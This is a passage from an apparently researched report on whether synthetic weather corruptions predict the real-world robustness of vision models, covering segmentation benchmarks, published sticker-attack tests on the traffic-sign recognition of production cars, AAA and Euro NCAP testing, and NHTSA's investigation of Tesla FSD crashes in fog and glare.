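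The result is strong evidence that a model's average score on digital corruptions doesn't measure its robustness to every kind of change. It is much weaker evidence about fog or dirty lenses, because none of the real-world datasets isolates such a condition. They contain new photographs, objects in unusual settings, video frames and pictures chosen because an earlier model got them wrong. Taori and colleagues accept that a particular corruption might still predict a particular real condition.

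*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), whose lead author also led the work on ImageNet-C, tested one such condition, blur. The researchers searched the photo site Flickr for ImageNet's object names plus the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 pictures. Every technique that improved scores on ImageNet-C also did so on the real blurry pictures. They concluded that ImageNet-C can track performance on real corruptions.

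*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) lists the four techniques: larger models, self-attention (which lets a network relate distant parts of a picture), varied edits to the training pictures, and pretraining. All four helped with both digital corruptions and real blur. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, only larger models and varied edits helped.

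The two sides were partly answering different questions. Digital blur can predict the effect of real blur without predicting how well a classifier will perform on new photographs or a sculpture. But the blur result doesn't meet Taori and colleagues' standard, because larger models and pretraining often reduce errors on all kinds of pictures. Four techniques that help in both tests are also much weaker evidence than a correlation across more than 100 models. Blur is one of the easier conditions to imitate, so a digital version that works for blur might not work for fog.

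Later results are mixed. The combination of AugMix and DeepAugment had the lowest error rate on the real blurry pictures, but in the ImageNet-ES experiments described earlier it raised scores only on the digital benchmark. Agnihotri and colleagues' result for snow, however, supports the view that some digital corruptions are useful.

### Weather from an image generator

*Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), a study of 40 segmentation models by Loiseau, Vu and colleagues, includes the missing comparison with clean scores. It took models trained on Cityscapes and tested them on ACDC, clean Cityscapes pictures and pictures made by Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text.

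They first trained an add-on called ControlNet, which makes Stable Diffusion follow a map showing where the road, cars, buildings and other classes should be. They used no real bad-weather pictures in this training. They then gave the program maps from Cityscapes pictures, each with a short description and a phrase such as "in snow", and it drew a new street with the same layout. Unlike the digital approximations discussed so far, the new picture keeps only the layout of the original photograph, so the map still serves as the label.

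The table compares several kinds of test pictures. Each number is the correlation between the models' scores on those pictures and their scores in the real condition.

| Test pictures | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Cityscapes | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet-C fog | 0.70 | – | – | – |
| Fog rendered from distances | 0.82 | – | – | – |
| TSIT, a network trained on real bad-weather pictures | – | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
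| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| SDXL, a larger version | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Models' scores on clean pictures predict their performance in fog quite well but their performance at night badly, so generated pictures improve predictions most at night. In fog, pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicted performance no better than clean pictures did. About 500 generated pictures were enough for a stable result.

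Scores on ImageNet-C fog predicted real scores slightly less well than scores on clean pictures did. With 40 models, the difference between 0.70 and 0.78 could be chance, but there is no sign that adding this fog improved the prediction. Fog that thickens with distance did better, as the optics would suggest, although its lead over clean pictures was also small.

The correlation of 0.70 is twice the 0.349 that Agnihotri and colleagues found for the same kind of fog and the same real dataset. The two studies used different sets of models, and perhaps different severities. Since the correlation can change this much between studies, it should not be treated as a fixed property of the corruption.

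The clean scores also allow a rough check of Agnihotri and colleagues' average. The partial correlation measures how closely digital and real scores agree after removing what clean scores can predict:

(r_DR − r_CD·r_CR) / √((1 − r_CD²)(1 − r_CR²))

The correlation between digital and real scores is 0.759, and the correlation between clean and real scores averages about 0.6 over the four conditions in the table. The correlation between clean and digital scores is unknown. If it were 0.8, the partial correlation between digital and real scores, controlling for clean scores, would be (0.759 − 0.8 × 0.6)/√((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.6²)), or about 0.58. Values of 0.7 or 0.9 would give about 0.59 and 0.63.

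This estimate is rough because it mixes results from two sets of models. But it suggests that scores on digital corruptions contain information that clean scores lack, and that the models' general quality explains only part of the 0.759.

### The right order at the wrong level

Results for four of the models in snow show what the generated pictures can and can't predict. The scores are mIoU in percent.

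| Model | Clean | Generated snow | Real snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 69.5 | 34.4 | 36.6 |
| DeepLab | 80.8 | 40.7 | 45.0 |
| SegFormer | 80.9 | 43.9 | 57.3 |
| SETR | 76.9 | 46.5 | 61.7 |

A developer who relied on clean scores would have considered DeepLab and SegFormer equal and preferred either to SETR. In real snow, SegFormer beat DeepLab by 12 points and SETR did best. All four models ranked in the same order on generated snow as on real snow.

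However, the differences between models looked much smaller in generated snow than in real snow. SETR led MobileNet by 12 points in generated snow and by 25 in real snow. A developer who saw only the 12-point gap might reasonably have accepted MobileNet to save computing time.

The direction of the gap between generated and real scores also depends on the condition. In the study's graphs, models scored roughly 35 to 50 percent in generated fog and 50 to 80 percent in real fog. At night, they scored about 20 to 50 percent on generated pictures and 0 to 40 percent on real ones. The generated fog was too hard and the generated night too easy, so a single correction wouldn't fix both.

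Some of the errors may come from the labels. Loiseau and colleagues assume that each generated picture matches the map it was made from. If the program draws a hedge where the map has a fence, a model that correctly identifies the hedge loses points. It is also unclear whether pavement buried under snow should still count as pavement. ACDC's annotators used the clear pictures to label what was under the snow, and the generated set follows the same rule.

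### Resemblance and prediction again

The study also used FID, a measure of the statistical distance between two sets of pictures, to compare each test set with the real pictures. ImageNet-C snow was further from real snow (an FID of 211) than unaltered Cityscapes pictures were (195). Yet in Agnihotri and colleagues' study, models' scores in digital snow closely tracked their scores in real snow.

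Night pictures made by TSIT are a cleaner example, because both measurements come from the same study. They were farther from real night pictures (an FID of 254) than ordinary daytime pictures were (237), but scores on them correlated better with real scores (0.83, compared with 0.39 for the daytime pictures). FID also reflects differences in street layout, which may have little to do with how weather affects a model. A developer who chose test pictures by FID could easily pick the wrong set.

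### Signs, and confidence

A high correlation for the average score can hide low ones for particular classes. A supplement to *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* gives the correlation between generated and real scores for each of the 19 classes. For traffic signs, it was 0.82 at night but only 0.33 in fog. Also in fog, it was 0.73 for cars and 0.03 for walls. The average over all classes is steadier because errors in different classes partly cancel out, but for a developer whose system has to read signs, the 0.33 matters more.

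Loiseau and colleagues also used the generated pictures to adjust the models' confidence. When a model is well calibrated, predictions made with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Models are often overconfident in unfamiliar weather. In each of the four conditions, the adjustment improved calibration in real weather for at least 90 percent of the 40 models.

Calibration in real rain also improved for all 40 models when the researchers made the adjustment with pictures of many cities, seasons and kinds of weather, but no rain. The adjustment evidently needs pictures that are unfamiliar to the model, not pictures of rain. Its success with generated rain is therefore weak evidence that generated pictures can get more than the ranking right, or that generated rain affects a model as real rain does.

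## Production vehicles: controlled tests and crash investigations

Software in a production car combines many camera frames before it applies the brakes. Some cars also use radar, and the system may warn the driver when the camera's view is poor. Manufacturers keep most details of these systems secret, so outsiders have to test the whole car or study its crashes.

### Sticker attacks on four cars

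In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published sticker attacks on the sign recognition in four production cars. The cars were four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they don't reveal which four they tested or which result belongs to which car.

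The team chose three methods of hiding a sign, each of which had worked on real signs against detectors it wasn't designed for. One is RP2, which Eykholt and colleagues used against detectors in 2018, and the others are SIB and FTE. None of the code was public, so the team rebuilt each method and roughly matched or exceeded its original success rate. The cars' software is secret, so the team computed the patterns against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

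One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, making five pairs of car and sign. Testing each pair with three methods and two detectors gave 30 combinations. The team ran each combination three times on a rooftop car park in sunshine, starting about 50 metres from the sign at 5 mph (8 km/h). An attack succeeded if the car's display didn't show the sign when the driver needed it.

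| Method | Success against unfamiliar detectors, original papers | Successful combinations on cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Every car displayed every unaltered sign. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car on all three drives. Of the combinations tested, 6.7 percent worked, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. FTE, by far the best method against public detectors, did not work on any car.

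The two percentages measure different things, however. The original papers mostly averaged over video frames, while the car tests counted whole approaches to a sign. The low speed also helped the cars recognise signs. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph and less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so at the lower speed it gets about six times as many chances to recognise the sign. If an attack hid the sign in 90 percent of one-second stretches, independently of each other, it would hide the sign for a whole approach about two-thirds of the time at 30 mph, but only about a tenth of the time at 5 mph.

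Three drives are also too few to give a reliable result for any single combination. An attack that works on 60 percent of approaches would still fail three times in a row about 6 percent of the time. The overall pattern is better supported, because 28 combinations failed on all three drives.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. But that share includes every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands. Other models from the same brand may use different cameras or software.

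### Signs that a car stores

The team suspected that the cars were storing signs. To check, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign and waited up to a minute. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. For instance, the cars displayed a new speed limit only after passing the spot, although the sign had disappeared 60 seconds earlier.

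The tested cars remembered a sign's type and location until they had driven past it, however long that took. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. An ordinary tracker keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most.

A sticker that hides a sign in half of all frames can therefore fail completely. Wang and colleagues give the example of a sticker that never works in the first half of the car's approach and always works in the second. Its average success rate over frames is 50 percent, but its success rate on the whole system is zero because the car stores the sign in the first half. A fake sign succeeds every time, even if the car recognises it in only one half of the approach, because the car then stores it.

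To estimate the effect without a car, the researchers divide the approach into n equal stretches and calculate

S = f₁^k × f₂^k × … × fₙ^k, with k = d/(n·v·t)

Here f₁ is the share of first-stretch frames in which the attack hides the sign, d is the length of the approach, v is the car's speed and t is the time a car needs to store a sign. The car has d/(v·t) chances to store the sign, and the attack has to succeed at all of them.

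The researchers printed new signs, filmed them outdoors and ran the videos through the detectors the patterns were designed to fool. RP2 hid the sign in all frames beyond 25 metres but in only 10 percent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its success rate was 56.8 percent when averaged over frames, but 6.6 percent when calculated with the formula and averaged over several speeds and storage times. On the same two measures, SIB scored 87.1 and 45.1 percent, and FTE scored 47.5 and 5.2 percent.

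These system-level figures depend heavily on t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. For RP2 at 30 mph, the formula gives 15 percent if the car needs a full second to store the sign and 2 percent if it needs half a second. The formula also multiplies the shares as if the stretches were independent, but a pattern that works in one stretch because of the light that day will probably work in the next, so the formula may underestimate the danger.

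Memory also probably doesn't explain why the attacks failed on these particular cars. The one car that didn't store signs for 20 seconds or more resisted all six attacks, and the only car that any attack fooled did store them. The cars' detectors may instead respond differently from the public ones.

Memory still affects how developers interpret digital tests, most of which score single frames. A smear on the lens may hide a sign for a second, until the sign moves to a clean part of the picture. This does no harm if the car has already stored the sign, but a frame-by-frame score counts every miss. Memory makes false detections more serious, because a reflection that looks like a speed limit sign for one second could stay in memory until the car passes the sign's apparent location.

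Storing a sign's location can't help if the car recognises the sign too late. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop, assuming one second to react and firm braking of 7 metres per second squared. If fog hides a stop sign until the car is 15 metres away, storing its location then is of little use. This memory also works only for things that don't move, so it doesn't help when the car misses a pedestrian.

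### A wet windscreen and a dirty one

The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested the effects of water and dirt on four popular vehicles, which its engineers drove on a closed course, for *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021). HowStuffWorks' *Car Safety Systems Don't Always 'See' in Bad Weather, AAA Says* describes the vehicles as common SUVs with radar in the bumpers and a camera behind the windscreen.

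To simulate rain, a high-pressure pump fed water from a tank in the back of the car to a nozzle that sprayed the windscreen, according to Automotive Testing Technology International. This is a physical test of water on the glass, but it only approximates rain because it leaves out drops in the air, spray from other vehicles and reflections on a wet road.

AAA's *Rained Out* tested cars in simulated moderate to heavy rain. With automatic emergency braking on, they hit a stopped vehicle in 17 percent of runs at 25 mph and 33 percent at 35 mph. With lane keeping on, they crossed the lane markings 69 percent of the time. A car needs about twice the distance to brake from 35 mph as from 25, so the same delay in detecting the obstacle is more likely to end in a collision at the higher speed.

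These figures are totals for the wet runs, so they overstate the effect of the water if the cars made some of the same errors with a dry windscreen. They also combine four cars, so if each car made the same number of runs, one car that crashed in two-thirds of its 25 mph runs could account for the whole 17 percent.

The lane-keeping result is more informative about cameras than the emergency-braking result. Lane keeping depends on the camera because radar can't detect painted lines, while emergency braking can also use radar, which rain hardly affects.

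AAA also stamped a mixture of bugs, dirt and water onto the windscreen, which made only minor differences and didn't harm performance. The result fits the optical model, in which small specks close to the lens slightly dim a large area without hiding anything. A thicker layer might have caused failures, but a test with one kind of stamped dirt can't show how thick it would have to be.

### Glare in an official test

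Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, added more varied conditions to its tests in 2026. It calls these variations robustness layers. Palao, Schram and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that the change is meant to reward systems that work consistently in realistic conditions as well as idealised ones.

Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) has five headings for frontal collisions: speed, starting position, infrastructure or clutter, obstruction, and glare. The obstruction layer seems to concern objects that hide the target from the car rather than dirt on the camera, since the main protocol, *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), has an appendix of obstruction dimensions. Fog, rain and lens dirt have no heading of their own.

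In Euro NCAP's tests, manufacturers first predict how their car will perform, and a laboratory then checks the predictions on a test track. If a manufacturer used simulation to predict performance in glare, comparing its predictions with the track results would test whether the simulated and measured performance levels agree for a complete car. The comparison would be most useful if Euro NCAP published both sets of numbers and the manufacturer explained how it made its predictions.

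A poor result on the track wouldn't necessarily mean that the camera failed. Perez (2026), in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, measures how the layers affect the sensors alone and points out that a car's overall performance also depends on its control software. A car may detect a pedestrian in glare and still brake late because its software is set to brake only at a higher level of confidence.

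### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

The most detailed public record of a production system in poor visibility comes from a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. It relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software that is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

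The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened the investigation on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, that car was a 2021 Model Y and the other three were Model 3s.

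By March 2026, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. On 18 March it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA26002) covering an estimated 3.2 million cars. In its closing summary of the first phase, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

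Tesla's records include further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD either didn't detect that its view was degraded or didn't warn the driver in time. In each of these crashes, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them, and it implies that the other six would have happened anyway. In its opening summary for the second phase, NHTSA expresses concern about both the original software and the updated version. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

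### Noticing an impaired camera

Fog can easily cause two separate faults, missing an object and failing to detect that the camera is impaired. A detector that misses a car in fog gives the same output as it would on an empty road, so the list of detected objects can't reveal that the camera is impaired. The vehicle needs a separate check of the image, for example for lost contrast or large saturated areas.

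Dirt on a lens and low sun should be easier to recognise than fog. Dirt stays at the same pixels while the scene moves, and low sun saturates part of the picture. Fog can thicken gradually over several minutes, and a plain grey wall or an overcast sky has low contrast too. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (2025), a study for NHTSA by Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, examines even slower changes, caused by lasting damage and by deposits that build up on cameras, radar and lidar. Comparing a camera's picture with the previous day's won't reveal much if the picture deteriorates only a little each week.

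The warning also has to arrive early enough. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks for three separate delays: from when the fog or glare comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert until FSD disengages. If recognition took two seconds, the alert one more, and the driver another two to take over, a car at 100 km/h would travel 139 metres in that time, farther than anyone can see in dense fog.

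A more sensitive monitor would warn sooner but also give more false alarms. If the cameras were impaired in 0.5 percent of driving minutes, and the monitor gave an alert in 90 percent of those minutes and 1 percent of the others, only 31 percent of its alerts would be genuine. Drivers may learn to ignore the alerts, and the manufacturer has a reason to make them rarer or less intrusive.

In 2024, Tesla changed the alert for degraded visibility from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why Tesla made these changes and whether it tested their effect on drivers. It also asks how often the monitor has been right and wrong, how many images of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test it, and what trade-offs Tesla made when it reduced false braking in poor visibility.

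Cars with radar can also fail to warn the driver. The AAA researchers said some systems may warn the driver or switch off in extreme conditions, but according to CarPro's *AAA heavy rain affects vehicle safety systems*, the simulated rain triggered no such alert.

Developers could use digital approximations to test a monitor as well as a detector. They could add fog of known density to clear driving videos and record the visibility at which the detector starts to miss cars and at which the monitor gives its alert. The dangerous range is between the two, where the detector already misses cars but the monitor hasn't yet alerted the driver. Developers would need to check the result in real fog, because a monitor might respond to artefacts in the rendered fog.

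### The claim that photon counting eliminates the problem

Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation its cameras experience in glare, according to NHTSA's summary from March. When the summary was written, NHTSA had no information on when Tesla had deployed the related update to its warning software or which cars had it.

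The name doesn't explain how the method works. If it means that Tesla's networks receive raw sensor values instead of finished pictures, there is good reason to expect some improvement, because raw values keep small differences that a tone curve and an 8-bit file would lose. In the earlier example of a sign 50 metres away in fog with 50-metre visibility, the white and red parts differ by about 4 levels in an 8-bit finished picture and about 120 levels in a 12-bit raw one.

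Like a wider dynamic range, though, raw values can't separate stray light from the light of the scene or restore detail in saturated pixels. So the claim that the method eliminates degradation is much harder to believe than a claim that it reduces degradation. In the July letter, NHTSA asks to what extent the method mitigates or eliminates glare, which cars and software versions have it, and whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

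### Asking for distances

In the July letter, NHTSA also requests information that no benchmark in this field can provide. It asks for the maximum distance at which FSD can detect an object, and the maximum at which it can classify one, in clear and well-lit conditions, in fog, in smoke and in glare. Where severity varies, it also asks for the physical conditions, such as visibility range or fog density. Finally, it asks how accurately the system measures relative speed in each condition.

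A detection distance can be converted directly into a safe speed, unlike the numbered severity levels of ImageNet-C. With the same reaction time and braking as before, a car that detects obstacles at 60 metres can stop in time from about 82 km/h. A detection distance in fog means little without the visibility, because an object 80 metres away keeps 45 percent of its contrast when visibility is 300 metres but only 9 percent when it is 100 metres.

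NHTSA's request for both distances is sensible because a system may detect that something is ahead well before it can tell a stopped lorry from an overhead sign. If Tesla has no such measurements, NHTSA asks for comparable test data. If Tesla has none of those either, it has to describe how it expects performance to differ from ideal conditions and explain why. A digital approximation with a distance map and a known scattering coefficient could provide an estimate, but physical tests would have to confirm it.

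The letter covers only conditions that the car "cannot clear". According to a footnote, wipers may clear general rain, headlights may deal with darkness, and exposure compensation may address light shining into the camera. This keeps the investigation manageable but overestimates what these measures can do. Wipers don't remove rain from the air, headlights leave much of the scene dark, and a shorter exposure doesn't remove glare. The definition also determines which crashes count, so NHTSA's list provides little information about ordinary rain or night driving.

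### Tesla's position

Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting and the individual crashes. The request for distances was not among the eight, so that answer was still due on 12 August. In early October, there was still no sign of a published reply.

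In an email to Tesla, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, notes that the company's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive whenever they use FSD. By that standard, the driver should see the fog and take over even without an alert. But Topka also points to public statements by Tesla that suggest drivers will need to pay less attention. The July letter quotes a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and a company post that says FSD can drive in a whiteout. NHTSA asks whether each statement is accurate.

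Musk has also defended dropping radar. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes him as saying that the cameras had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier, and that people drive with eyes and brains alone. Combining two sensors can give worse results if one often gives false readings. But that argument is stronger in clear weather than in fog, where the camera's signal fades and radar's hardly changes. NHTSA has asked for more material on an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what the company understood about the limits of cameras. The title doesn't show what the document concludes.

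Tesla also says that cars using FSD were 4.1 times less likely to crash than cars driven manually, over 100 million kilometres in Europe (Teslarati, *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection*, 2026). Even if this is right, FSD could still crash more often than manual driving in fog. Suppose that over equal distances in the same conditions, manual driving led to 41 crashes, one of them in fog, and FSD led to 10, three of them in fog. FSD would have 4.1 times fewer crashes overall but three times as many in fog.

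### Crashes without a denominator

The nine crashes show that a production system can fail in glare, fog or dust without detecting its own impairment in time. They can't show how often this happens. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, and the agency believes that some may be missing from the count. The distance driven in poor visibility with FSD engaged is also unknown. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode but not by weather, so even a complete answer wouldn't give a crash rate for fog.

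Crash records also leave out drives on which FSD handled fog safely or the driver took over in time. Nine crashes could result from frequent failures over a short distance in fog or rare failures over a very long one.

Even when a crash looks relevant, poor visibility may not have caused it. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a Tesla that drove into a closed section of a California freeway at night and hit a patrol car amid cones, flares and flashing lights. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Flashing lights made detectors miss parked cars in the experiments described earlier, but investigators haven't established that the lights affected this car's cameras or confirmed that FSD was active.

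The published crash records can't be used to test a digital approximation either, because they contain no visibility measurements and no pictures of the same scene in clear air. Tesla's recordings might allow such a test. NHTSA has requested video and vehicle data for each crash, and Tesla could film the same stretch of road on a clear day, add fog or glare to the new footage, and run the software version the car had at the time. If FSD lost track of the road or the vehicle ahead at about the same point as in the original recording, that would be evidence of case agreement on a production system. Outsiders may never see the result, since Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential.
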